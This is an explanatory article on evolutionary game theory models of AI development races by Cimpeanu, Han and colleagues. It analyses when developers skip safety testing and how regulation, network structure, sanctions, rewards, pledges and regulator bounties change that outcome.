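# Theodor Cimpeanu's models of AI races and what they say about regulation, incentives and safety compliance

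## The race model and why the length of a race matters for regulation

Theodor Cimpeanu, a modeller at the University of Stirling in Scotland, studies how incentives and social connections shape behaviour in a population. In part of this work, he and his co-authors model several developers racing to build the same powerful AI system, where careful testing slows a developer down. They study which developers will still test carefully and when a regulator should force the others to. They use small mathematical games and computer simulations because there is hardly any data on how developers trade safety against speed.

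Cimpeanu earned a doctorate at Teesside University in October 2022, supervised by The Anh Han, Simon Lynch and Yifeng Zeng. The thesis, *Cost Effective Interventions in Complex Networks using Agent-Based Modelling and Simulations*, is mostly about how institutions with small budgets should choose whom to reward or threaten to get people to cooperate, when some people have far more connections than others. AI regulation is the last of its four applications. Cimpeanu has since been a research fellow at the University of St Andrews, and appears in the University of Stirling's staff directory of April 2026 as a postdoctoral research fellow in Biological and Environmental Sciences. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2026), which Cimpeanu and Han wrote with sixteen others, examines whether journalists and commentators can help hold AI developers accountable.

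The race models began as Han's project. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on risks from powerful technologies, gave the project a grant of $224,747, according to the institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023). Teesside University led the project from November 2018 to July 2021, with partners in Lisbon and Brussels. The aim was to work out which rewards and punishments would make developers keep a safety agreement without slowing them more than necessary.

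The race model comes from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts defined the race and worked out when it goes wrong. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2020. Cimpeanu, who did not write that paper, then joined the four for *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022), which puts the same race on networks where some developers have many more rivals than others. All five designed the study and wrote it up, and Cimpeanu also wrote the software and made the figures. The payoffs and thresholds below come from the earlier paper and were Cimpeanu's starting point.

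### How a strategy spreads

Both papers use evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain animal behaviour. Ordinary game theory studies what fully rational players would do against each other, while evolutionary game theory assumes much less reasoning. Each agent in a population has a strategy, plays against other agents and collects a payoff. Occasionally an agent looks at another's results and switches to that agent's strategy if it seems to earn a higher payoff. The managers of an AI company could therefore decide to skip safety tests because they see that a competitor who skipped them is ahead, without working out the best strategy.

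In the simulations, the computer picks an agent A at random and then one of A's competitors, B. With f_A and f_B for their payoffs, A copies B with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(β(f_A − f_B))).

If the two earn the same, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as B's lead grows. The number β sets how much earnings count. At β = 0 agents copy at random, and at very high β they nearly always copy whoever earns more. Cimpeanu and colleagues use β = 1, which they justify with laboratory experiments on how people imitate. An agent then copies a competitor who is one unit ahead 73% of the time, and one who is five units ahead 99% of the time. People may not choose this way in an AI race, and researchers have since run the race game with human players.

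Han and colleagues add rare experiments, in which an agent tries another strategy at random. If these are rare enough, nearly everyone plays the same strategy at any given moment, and the outcome depends on how easily a single agent with a different strategy can take over. A strategy is risk-dominant when it takes over its rival's population more easily than the reverse. In a large, well-mixed population, where everybody plays against everybody, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. The risk-dominant strategy tends to spread.

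### The race and its payoffs

Two developers race to finish a project that takes W rounds at speed 1. In each round, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and gives a speed of 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and gives a speed s greater than 1, so a developer who always skips safety needs only W/s rounds. Products made along the way earn a total of b each round, which the developers split in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, B, and developers who finish together share it.

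Skipping safety carries two risks. In each round, customers may find out, with probability p_fo, and refuse the product, so the unsafe developer earns nothing from the market that round. A disaster may also occur, in which case the unsafe developer loses everything, including the prize. A developer who never takes precautions faces a disaster risk of p_r, and one who skips them half the time faces half that risk.

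Cimpeanu's paper has only two strategies, always SAFE and always UNSAFE. Han and colleagues also have a conditional strategy, which starts out safe and then repeats whatever its opponent did in the previous round. For the two unconditional strategies, the average payoffs per round look like this:

| Developer | Rival | Market income | Share of the prize | Chance of keeping both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
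| SAFE | SAFE | b/2 − c | B/(2W) | 1 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c | 0 | 1 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | (1 − p_fo)·sb/(s + 1) | sB/W | 1 − p_r |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 | sB/(2W) | 1 − p_r |

The prize column includes s because a fast developer wins the same prize in fewer rounds, so the prize is worth more per round.

The market income in the bottom row depends on whether customers catch one or both unsafe developers. An unsafe developer escapes notice with probability 1 − p_fo. It then gets half the market if its unsafe rival also escapes, and the whole market if customers catch the rival. Its expected market income is therefore (1 − p_fo)·[(1 − p_fo)·b/2 + p_fo·b] = (1 − p_fo²)·b/2. In the payoff matrix of their preprint, Cimpeanu and colleagues omit the square and print (1 − p_fo)·b/2, but they derive the squared version in the text. Han and colleagues also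 print the squared version, and the long-race results below depend on it.

### Short races

Han and colleagues describe an early regime in which the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the market's value per round, b. In their usual example, B = 10,000, W = 100 and b = 4, so the prize is worth 100 a round and the entire market 4. One can then ignore market income.

When would developers be better off if they all played safe? An all-safe population earns B/(2W) per head and an all-unsafe one earns (1 − p_r)·sB/(2W). Safety comes out ahead if

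p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads depends on the test against an even mix. A safe developer gets B/(2W) of prize money against another safe one and nothing at all against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets sB/W against a safe one and sB/(2W) against its own kind. These add up to 3sB/(2W), which the risk of disaster then cuts by the factor 1 − p_r. Safety is risk-dominant only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

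The second threshold is always higher than the first, and the gap between them is the dilemma region of the short race. If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk of losing everything falls between these values, developers would earn more if all of them were careful, but skipping safety still spreads.

With p_r = 0.5, p_fo = 0.5, c = 1 and market income included, two safe developers earn 51 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 38 each. But when an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer earns about 76 and the safe one earns 2. A developer therefore earns more by skipping safety, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and regulation that makes everyone play safe leaves every developer richer than if they all skipped safety.

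A regulator has less to do outside this region. Above 0.78, the danger is great enough that developers choose safety on their own. Below 0.33, they skip it, which is the better choice in the model because they gain more from speed than they lose to disasters. Han and colleagues warn that enforcing safety below 0.33 would forgo the largest gains in the model.

The detection probability p_fo appears in neither threshold. When customers catch an unsafe developer, it loses a few rounds' market income, which is small compared with the prize it can still win. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which a developer that is caught loses its market for many rounds, and the short-race results did not change. So exposure does very little in a short race unless the developer also loses the prize.

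Adding competitors widens the dilemma region. In the supplement to *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts extend the game to N teams and find that the lower threshold stays the same while the upper one rises. The upper threshold rises because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that skips safety, and that team wins. With five teams and s = 1.5, the dilemma region runs from 0.33 to 0.94.

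### Long races

In the late regime, the prize per round, B/W, is much smaller than b. For example, if the prize stays at 10,000 but the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. One can then ignore the prize and consider only the market, and detection begins to matter a great deal.

Take b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.6, so that customers catch an unsafe developer in six rounds out of ten. Market income per round, before any disaster, is then:

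| | Against SAFE | Against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE earns | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| UNSAFE earns | 0.96 | 1.28 |

The two SAFE entries add up to 3.04 and the two UNSAFE entries to 2.24, so safe developers earn more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals even if disasters never happen. Any risk of disaster widens their lead, so safety spreads at every level of risk. The reason is the top right entry, where a safe developer faces an unsafe rival and has the whole market to itself whenever customers catch the rival, which is often.

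Yet an all-unsafe population earns 1.28·(1 − p_r) per head and an all-safe one earns 1. The unsafe population does better as long as p_r is below 1 − 1/1.28, or about 0.22. This is a dilemma as well, turned round. Everyone pays for precautions that, at such low risk, cost the developers more than they save, and nobody can afford to be the first to stop. What would raise the developers' earnings here is more risk-taking. (With the preprint's misprinted entry, two unsafe developers would earn 0.8 each instead of 1.28, and the whole effect would vanish.)

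The group calls this case over-regulation because safety is enforced where, according to the model, faster and riskier development would have been collectively better. The detection probability is a simple stand-in for regulation, so varying it shows the effect. At a disaster risk of 0.1 and 60% detection, developers settle on safety and earn 1 each. With no detection, they settle on skipping safety and earn about 1.8 each. Han and colleagues also find that welfare falls as monitoring rises across low and middling risks. When the risk is high, an intermediate level of monitoring does best. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of the programme, summarises the group's position as rejecting both over-regulation and laissez-faire. The group later found that punishing unsafe developers can also lead to over-regulation, even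 in short races.

Anyone who checks these figures against the published formula will run into trouble. For the long race, Cimpeanu and colleagues state that safety becomes risk-dominant at

p_r = (4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1))/(b(1 + 3s)),

which comes to 0.64 with the numbers above. But this formula holds only when p_fo = 0. Han and colleagues derived it as a special case, the one in which safety has the hardest time, and their general formula has p_fo in it. At 60% detection the general formula gives a threshold below zero, which is another way of saying that safety always spreads. The slip matters for policy. Somebody who used 0.64 at 60% detection would conclude that between risks of 0.22 and 0.64 unsafe development takes over and a regulator must stop it, when in the model developers are already playing safe.

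The special case also shows how much the long-race result depends on monitoring. With no detection, an all-safe population does better above a risk of 0.5, but always-safe developers only outcompete unsafe ones above 0.64. Between those values, unsafe development spreads even though safety would be better collectively, as in the short race. Under the general formula with these values of b, c and s, the dilemma reverses once detection passes roughly 18%, and safety spreads at some risks where unsafe development would be better collectively. From about 49% upwards, safety spreads at any risk. Conditional developers, which Cimpeanu's paper leaves out, can compete with unsafe ones from a risk of 0.25 with no detection. This is well below the 0.5 at which an all-safe population starts to do better, so a population that includes them can end up too cautious even without monitoring.

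### What a regulator could take from this

The practical advice is to regulate short races first and not to apply the same rules to every race. In a March 2021 article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, Cimpeanu's colleagues called the short races "AI sprints" and the long ones "AI marathons". They wrote that hundreds of AI races were under way, towards goals as different as marketing software and military hardware, and that the ones due to finish soonest needed rules most urgently. Putting the same rules on the marathons could hold back useful work.

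Han and colleagues stress that a regulator does not need a precise forecast, only to know whether a race is early or late. The two regimes differ in how the prize per round compares with the income per round, not in calendar time, so "length" is a slightly misleading word. With a prize of B = 10,000 and an income of b = 4 per round, the two are equal when the race lasts 2,500 rounds. If the prize is a hundred times larger, they are equal at 250,000 rounds. If developers believe that the winner of a race will gain something enormous, they will behave as they would in a short race even if it takes decades, and the case for early regulation applies to them too.

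Han and colleagues themselves note that their model treats a distant goal such as human-level AI as one race, when in practice it would take many smaller ones of different lengths. They also note that W is fixed, although scandals over unsafe products might well lengthen a race by making the public lose trust in the whole field.

### Whose welfare the model counts

Han and colleagues define "social welfare" as the average payoff of the developers, so "collectively better" means that developers as a group earn more. Users and bystanders have no payoff in the game, so harm to them is not counted. In an extension that still counts only harm to developers, Han and colleagues examined disasters that also hit the safe developer in a race, and found that the boundary between collectively better and collectively worse does not move.

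The yardstick also measures earnings per round, so it favors speed for its own sake. Over an entire short race, two safe developers win B/2 each, and two unsafe ones win (1 − p_r)·B/2 each, which is less whenever the risk p_r is above zero. The region where skipping safety is collectively better in a short race exists only because the unsafe pair reaches the prize sooner. Measuring earnings per round is fair if a new race starts as soon as the old one ends, but it is much harder to defend if the prize can be won only once.

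Counting harm to people outside the race would change the thresholds considerably. If a disaster in the long race above also did 10 units of harm to the public per developer per round, two and a half times the value of the whole market, unsafe development would be better overall only when the risk of disaster was below about 0.02. The limit is 0.22 when only the developers' payoffs are counted. Safe development would therefore be better overall across most of the range labelled over-regulation in the model.

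## How the network between developers changes the need for regulation

The thresholds in the previous section assume that every developer competes with every other. Actual developers vary widely in how many rivals they have. A large company may compete in dozens of markets and a start-up in only one. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore placed the race on networks, where each agent runs a separate race against each of its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. Neighbours can also copy each other, and they compare their total payoffs when deciding whether to do so.

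### The four populations

One population is well-mixed and has 100 agents. Another is a 32 by 32 square lattice of 1,024 agents, each with exactly four neighbours. The other two are scale-free networks of 1,000 agents. Their agents also average four links, but most have fewer and a few hubs have very many.

Both scale-free networks grow by one agent at a time. In the Barabási–Albert model, a newcomer links to two existing agents and tends to choose those that already have many links. In the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin model, the newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the agents at both ends. This also favours well-connected agents, since they have more links that could be picked, but it creates a triangle each time, so an agent's rivals are often each other's rivals too, a property called clustering. Links are equally uneven in both models. The standard formulas imply that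 about half of the 1,000 agents have only two links, while the largest hub has around 60.

Cimpeanu and colleagues generated ten networks of each scale-free type and ran 25 simulations on each network. Every simulation started with a random mix of SAFE and UNSAFE agents and ran for 10,000 generations, with each agent reconsidering its choice about once per generation.

### What the network changes

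Placing developers on a lattice changes almost nothing compared with a well-mixed population, except that in short races a little safe development appears just below the upper threshold, where the well-mixed population had none. A lattice with eight neighbours per agent gives nearly the same result. The network matters when some developers have far more rivals than others, since having few rivals does not make developers more careful.

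In short races on scale-free networks, developers keep choosing safety at many more levels of risk. The networks shrink the dilemma region (risks of 0.33 to 0.78 when s = 1.5) from the upper end. Safe development is clearly more common at risks of 0.5 and 0.65, above all on the highly clustered network. Near the lower end of the region, the network does not help, and a regulator still has to step in. *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, a short summary of the work by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, still recommends regulation when a race is short or when nobody knows how long it will be.

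In long races, the problem in a well-mixed population was over-regulation. At 60% detection, developers are needlessly safe when the risk is below 0.22. On scale-free networks, unsafe development survives at these low risks, and Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that long races then need very little regulation. But some unsafe development also survives above 0.22, where it leaves the developers worse off. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe this as rare and count it as a drawback. If harm to the public counts as well, much of what they treat as an improvement also has a drawback.

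### Why hubs matter

The short-race payoffs from the previous section show how a hub can spread safety. At a disaster risk of 0.5, two safe developers earn 51 each, and two unsafe ones earn 38 each. In a mixed pair, the safe developer earns 2 and the unsafe one earns 76.

In an example with two hubs, one safe and one unsafe, each hub has 60 rivals, half of them safe. The safe hub earns about 1,600 and the unsafe hub about 3,400. A small developer with four links earns at most 300, so it copies whichever hub it is linked to. Once all the small developers have done this, the safe hub has 60 safe rivals and earns about 3,060, while the unsafe hub has no safe rivals left to exploit and earns about 2,300. If the unsafe hub then compares itself with the safe hub, it will switch to being safe, and its followers will do the same.

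If the two hubs had compared themselves with each other at the start, the unsafe one would have won. They seldom do, because an agent looks at one neighbour at a time and most of a hub's neighbours have few connections. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, describe the same sequence in a general cooperation game. In one of their runs, the last uncooperative hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 steps, and cooperation jumped as its followers switched too.

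The same arithmetic suggests why the network fails when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.5, more than a third of an unsafe hub's rivals must be safe for it to out-earn a safe hub of the same size whose rivals are all safe. At a risk of 0.35, only two of its 60 rivals need to be safe.

In a long race, the two strategies earn similar amounts per rival, so the number of rivals can matter more than the strategy. With 60% detection and a risk of 0.3, two safe developers earn 1.00 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.90 each. An unsafe hub with 60 unsafe rivals therefore earns 54, while a safe hub with 50 safe rivals earns 50. The safe hub may then copy the unsafe strategy, even though it is worse for both. This is probably how unsafe development persists where safe development would earn more.

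These results depend on agents comparing total payoffs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each agent's payoff by its number of links, scale-free networks lost most of their benefit and behaved much like the well-mixed population, with slight gains in the short-race dilemma region. In part of the long-race range, they produced more unwanted unsafe development than either the well-mixed population or the lattice.

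Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest reading the division of payoffs by number of links as a cost of maintaining those links. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, tested such a cost in a prisoner's dilemma with 5,000 players, where two cooperators earn 1 each. Charging everyone the same fee per link makes no difference on a network where all players have the same number of links. On a scale-free network, a fee of 0.24 was enough to reverse the direction of influence, because hubs made a loss on their many links and began to copy poorly connected players. At a fee of 1, the scale-free network had no advantage left. Szolnoki and colleagues found that cooperation declined gradually as they moved from total payoffs to averages per link, so a partial adjustment preserves part of the benefit.

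These simulations cannot show which comparison AI developers actually make. A company deciding how much to test a product would plausibly look at what competitors earn on similar products rather than at a much larger company's total profit. If so, the network offers little protection.

### Fixing the hubs to safety

Cimpeanu and colleagues also examined what a regulator could achieve by targeting the hubs. They made some agents always play SAFE, whatever they earned, starting with the most connected and working down through the top 10%, or 100 of the 1,000 agents. These "safety zealots" represent developers that a regulator forces to comply or that have committed themselves to safety. The paper counts an agent as a hub if it has at least a third as many links as the most connected agent. By the formulas above, only ten to fifteen agents qualify, so most of the 100 zealots have a middling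 number of links.

In a short race with a risk of 0.5, unsafe development fell sharply as Cimpeanu and colleagues turned the hubs into zealots. It fell more slowly as they converted the best-connected of the middling agents, and then levelled off. The effect was stronger on the highly clustered network. When they converted the same 100 agents in the opposite order, leaving the hubs until last, unsafe development did not fall sharply at the start. In a well-mixed population, turning 10% of the agents into zealots hardly affected the rest.

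They also tried a short race with a risk of 0.1, where developers as a group earn more by skipping safety. Unsafe development declined much more slowly in this race, and many of the other developers kept their speed.

Zealots had a much stronger effect in long races. Placing a single zealot, 0.1% of the population, in the largest hub was usually enough to make every developer safe. This outcome is in the developers' collective interest when the risk is 0.3. When the risk is 0.1, it stifles beneficial innovation, because developers earn 1.00 each per round if all are safe but would earn about 1.15 if all were unsafe.

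Zealots did not fully solve the problem in short races, so Cimpeanu and colleagues tried helping them. In one version they gave the zealots funding, adding ten million to their payoffs so that any neighbour who looked at a zealot would copy it. In another they gave the zealots extra speed, adding 200 per round as if they were winning the prize twice as fast. Both changes improved safety only slightly. Funding worked better when the risk was low, and extra speed when it was high.

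Funding a zealot encourages other developers to copy it, but does not protect those that do. A developer that switches to safety still earns 2 against each unsafe rival, while the rival earns 76, so the developer may soon switch back. The supplement describes the zealots as a random 10% of the high-degree agents. If this means hubs as the paper defines them, the test included only one or two zealots, and funding a larger group might still work.

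### How far the advice holds

Cimpeanu and colleagues advise regulators to concentrate on a small, well-connected minority of developers. Their simulations support this for short races if developers compare total payoffs. They also claim that the approach works under uncertainty without sacrificing innovation, but this does not fit their own result for long races at low risk.

However, making a long race needlessly safe does less harm than leaving a short race unsafe. In the example above, the first mistake reduces developers' income by about 13%, while the second reduces it by 25% at a risk of 0.5. Including harm to the public would further strengthen the case for safety. A regulator that does not know whether the race will be long or short therefore still has a reason to begin with the hubs.

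In a short race, a safe hub whose 60 rivals are all unsafe earns about 108 per round. An unsafe rival with four links earns about 190, so it has no reason to copy the hub. Two safe rivals are enough to put the hub ahead. The simulations start with half of the agents safe, so safe hubs have this support from the beginning and their rivals should start copying them early.

The model also keeps the network fixed. A hub that tests carefully while its rivals do not will lose every prize but keep all its links and influence. A real company in this position would probably lose customers and investors, and therefore the prominence that made it worth targeting.

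The paper's other suggestion, to increase diversity among developers, has much weaker support. "Diversity" here means inequality in the number of links, with a few very well-connected developers and many that have few links. Cimpeanu and colleagues compared networks in which everyone has the same number of links with two very unequal networks. They tested nothing in between, so their results do not show that making an existing industry somewhat more unequal would make it safer. They mention changing the links between developers, or developers' access to information, as possible methods, but leave both to later research.

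### Paying for good behaviour

Cimpeanu also studied institutions that reward agents for behaving well, both before and after the race paper. These studies use general cooperation games, which have no race for a prize and no disasters, and are not models of AI. They apply to AI regulation only by analogy, as evidence about whom an institution with a limited budget should pay.

Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019), in *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks*, simulated 5,000 agents on the same two kinds of scale-free network. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.8 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Each agent then copies its most successful neighbour. An outside institution can pay cooperators a bonus, and the study compares three rules for choosing them:

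- pay every cooperator whenever cooperation in the whole population is below some level;
- pay only cooperators with enough links;
- pay only cooperators with few cooperating neighbours.

They ran each setting 30 times on each of ten networks, and no rule suited both highly clustered networks and those with little clustering. On the highly clustered network, a small bonus to all cooperators brought full cooperation, and continuing to pay it after more than half of the agents cooperated only raised the total cost. On the network with little clustering, cooperation was already high, and a bonus could reduce it. A medium-sized bonus helped cooperators survive among defectors but didn't make them successful enough to convert the defectors. The defectors kept exploiting them, and cooperation rose and fell in cycles while the institution kept paying.

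Rewarding only the hubs had little effect on this network, because the remaining defectors were around poorly connected agents that the hubs did not reach. Choosing whom to reward by neighbourhood was the rule most likely to backfire, but it could also produce full cooperation if the bonus was large enough.

In *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (2023), Cimpeanu, Santos and Han repeated the study and added simulations of 2,000 agents who imitate with some randomness, as in the race model. The 2019 paper had predicted that randomness would make the harmful cycles rarer. Instead, bonuses that were too small damaged cooperation on the highly clustered network as well. Promoting cooperation there still cost at most a tenth as much as on the other network. In the doctoral thesis, Cimpeanu concludes that reckless intervention can make cooperation collapse.

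Whether targeting hubs is good value also depends on how much an institution wants to achieve. Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues (2022), in *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. They simulated 2,000 agents and looked for the cheapest way to make a given share of them propose fair divisions. The table gives the total cost in thousands of payoff units.

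| Network | Institution chooses by | 75% fair | 90% fair | 99% fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little clustering | Number of links | 67 | 143 | 513 |
| Little clustering | Neighbourhood | 113 | 113 | 113 |
| High clustering | Number of links | 25 | 158 | 1,261 |
| High clustering | Neighbourhood | 123 | 123 | 123 |

Paying hubs is cheap if a quarter of the agents may remain unfair. For near-total fairness, paying hubs costs between four and ten times as much as choosing whom to pay by neighbourhood, again because hubs have too little influence over poorly connected agents. If AI developers respond in a similar way, a regulator that cannot tolerate even a few unsafe ones should not rely on the hubs alone. The results for zealots in short races support this too, since the zealots' effect levelled off before everyone was safe.

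The cheapest scheme for an institution may also not be the best one for the population. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), which Han co-wrote without Cimpeanu, defines welfare as everyone's total payoff minus what the institution spends. A bonus that costs the institution 1 and gives the recipient 1 cancels out in this sum, so it changes welfare only by changing behaviour. The study found a significant gap between the bonus that secures cooperation most cheaply and the one that maximises welfare.

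## When sanctions, rewards and regulators produce safe development

A safety zealot gives its rivals a safe developer to copy, but an unsafe developer still reaches the prize first. Han's group tried to remove that advantage in two papers. Cimpeanu did not write them, but the later work on regulators builds on them. The earlier paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), lets developers change each other's speed.

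### Slowing unsafe developers and helping safe ones

In the short race, in a well-mixed population, punishing and rewarding developers both always play SAFE. If a rival skipped safety in the previous round, a punishing developer gives up s_α of its own speed to cut the rival's speed by s_β. In practice, it could do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. A rewarding developer gives up s_α of its own speed to add s_β to the speed of a safe rival, for example by sharing staff or knowledge.

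Suppose a sanction slows both sides equally. If it is at least as large as s, neither developer can finish, and punishing is risk-dominant against skipping safety throughout the dilemma region. If it is smaller, the unsafe developer still wins, only later. Punishing is then risk-dominant when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r), where r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

is the number of rounds that the unsafe developer now needs. With s = 1.5 and W = 100, a sanction of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.60. The unsafe developer needs 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth about 50 per round to it instead of 150.

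This sanction also stops the punisher's own progress, but the punisher loses very little, because a safe developer was going to lose the prize to an unsafe one anyway. Even inefficient sanctions can therefore work in a race, whereas in ordinary cooperation games punishment has to do little harm to the punisher. However, a company that cared about winning but not about when it won would have little reason to change, because it would still collect the whole prize.

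Over-regulation begins when sanctions become efficient. Suppose a sanction slows the punisher by only 0.3 and the offender by 1. The punisher then wins the race, moving at 0.7 to the offender's 0.5. Against an even mix of punishers and unsafe developers, punishing now earns more than skipping safety at every level of disaster risk, including zero. But at a risk of 0.25, developers would each earn about 58 per round if everyone skipped safety, and only 51 if everyone were safe. This problem generally arises when the sanction slows the offender by at least s − 1 more than the punisher, where s is an unsafe developer's normal speed and a safe developer's is 1, and the punisher can still move.

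Rewards have to meet a stricter condition. Rewarding is risk-dominant against skipping safety when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s),

so it improves on plain safe development only if the help is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. If a developer gives up 1.5 to add 3 to its rival's speed, the threshold falls to 0.44. Two such developers race at speed 2.5, well above the 1.5 of an unsafe one, which is a generous assumption about what sharing staff can do.

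In their preprint, Han and colleagues report how many developers skip safety at a disaster risk of 0.75, near the top of the dilemma region:

| Incentive | Unsafe with punishers | Unsafe with rewarders |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, changes the other's speed by 1 | 34% | 90% |
| Costs 1.5, changes it by 3 | 26% | 16% |
| The same, with imitation ten times as sensitive to earnings | 72% | 0% |

Neither incentive is stable, because developers who play safe without punishing or rewarding anyone can replace those who do. They earn more than rewarders, and as much as punishers while everybody is safe. Once they have taken over, unsafe development can return. Punishers also struggle to spread among unsafe developers, since a lone punisher earns less than its rivals. A lone rewarder also earns less, but once a few rewarders meet each other, they earn far more than their rivals.

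The same instability keeps rewards from causing over-regulation. At low risk, developers who reward safety give way to safe developers who don't, who then give way to unsafe ones. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Using rewards under uncertainty protects innovation better than safety. A reward that costs the giver as much as the recipient gains is harmless at low risk but leaves 90% of developers unsafe at high risk.

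### Punishing only broken pledges

A regulator that could measure the risk would simply switch sanctions off when it was low. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that works without this knowledge. Before a race, each developer can pledge to play SAFE, at a small cost. The pledge takes effect only if the rival makes it too, and only a developer that then breaks it faces a sanction. The model has five strategies:

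- pledge, keep the pledge and punish a rival that breaks it;
- pledge and keep the pledge, but leave punishment to others;
- pledge and then skip safety;
- refuse to pledge and skip safety openly;
- refuse to pledge but play SAFE anyway.

Developers who keep their pledges play SAFE only when the rival has also pledged, and this condition matters as much as the sanctions do. With s = 1.5, and ignoring market income and the cost of pledging, two pledge-keepers earn 50 each per round. If either side is an open risk-taker, who refuses to pledge, both skip safety and earn 75·(1 − p_r) each. Pledging therefore beats open risk-taking when 50 > 75·(1 − p_r), or p_r > 1 − 1/s. Developers are better off if all of them are safe above exactly the same threshold. Below it, they refuse to pledge and nobody punishes them.

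Sanctions are still necessary against cheats, who pledge to develop safely and then race ahead of a rival that trusted them. In the simulations, developers who openly take risks dominate at low risk, and those who keep their pledge and punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the dilemma region. At higher risks, developers play safe without pledging. Some cheats survive if punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender. Replacing the punishers with an outside institution gives similar results.

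The scheme is demanding because a developer must know whether its rival has pledged and be ready to abandon safety if the rival has not. A safety-minded company might refuse to do that. Also, letting developers opt out is harmless only if a disaster cannot hurt the public.

### Threatening punishment

Cimpeanu's own work on sanctions is about making them visible. Cimpeanu and Han wrote *Making an Example* (2020) under the grant for the AI race project, but it models one-off cooperation games rather than a race. Punishers signal that they punish, and a new type of defector recognises the signal and avoids punishment out of fear. The paper concludes that advertising punishment prevents bad behaviour and that fear effectively promotes cooperation. Their short conference paper, *Fear of Punishment Promotes the Emergence of Cooperation and Enhanced Social Welfare*, presents the same mechanism.

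A signalled threat could save money, since nobody has to pay to punish a defector who has already backed down. It helps most where punishment is expensive, which is the usual difficulty in cooperation games. In the AI race, a threat would presumably share the weakness of actual sanctions, because it would frighten developers into safety even when the risk is low. Threatening to punish only broken pledges would avoid this.

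### Why regulators do not enforce

The pledge model assumes that the institution punishing developers always does its job. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and treat regulators as agents with their own interests, such as private audit firms to which a government delegates enforcement. Cimpeanu is one of the eleven authors. The work came out of a workshop on modelling AI governance, and the final version appeared in *Applied Mathematics and Computation* in 2026.

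The model has separate populations of users, developers (which the paper calls creators) and regulators, and each agent copies successful agents of its own kind. A user adopts an AI system or does not. A developer complies with the safety rules or breaks them, and a regulator enforces the rules or slacks. When the user adopts, the payoffs are:

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
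|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Complies | Slacks | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Breaks rules | Enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Breaks rules | Slacks | εb_U | b_P | b_R |

Here b_U is the user's benefit from safe AI, and ε is the fraction of it that remains if the AI is unsafe. A negative ε means unsafe AI harms the user. The developer earns b_P from the sale, pays c_P if it complies, and pays a fine u if an enforcing regulator catches it not complying. The regulator receives funding b_R when the user adopts, pays c_R to enforce, and pays a further v to punish an offender. If the user does not adopt, nobody earns anything, but complying developers still pay c_P and enforcing regulators still pay c_R.

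Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce. A developer gains uxz − c_P by complying. In the usual example, with u = 1.5 and c_P = 0.5, compliance pays if everybody adopts and more than a third of regulators enforce. But a regulator's gain from enforcing is

−c_R − x(1 − y)v,

which is always negative. Enforcement costs c_R even when every developer complies, and catching offenders only adds to the bill. The fine u does not appear in the expression, so raising it does nothing to make regulators enforce. They all end up slacking, and developers stop complying. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it is still worth something to them (ε above zero) and reject AI altogether if it harms them.

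### Paying regulators for each offender

One remedy is for the government to pay a regulator a bounty, b_fo, for each offender it catches. The gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v).

Regulators can gain from enforcing the rules, but only while enough developers break them. If c_R = 0.5, the net bounty b_fo − v is 1.5 and all users adopt, regulators gain only when more than a third of developers are breaking the rules. Alalawi and colleagues find that the system can then cycle. Regulators enforce when many developers are unsafe, developers start to comply, regulators lose their bounties and enforce less, and unsafe development returns. From some starting points, users never begin to trust AI, so nobody adopts, complies or enforces.

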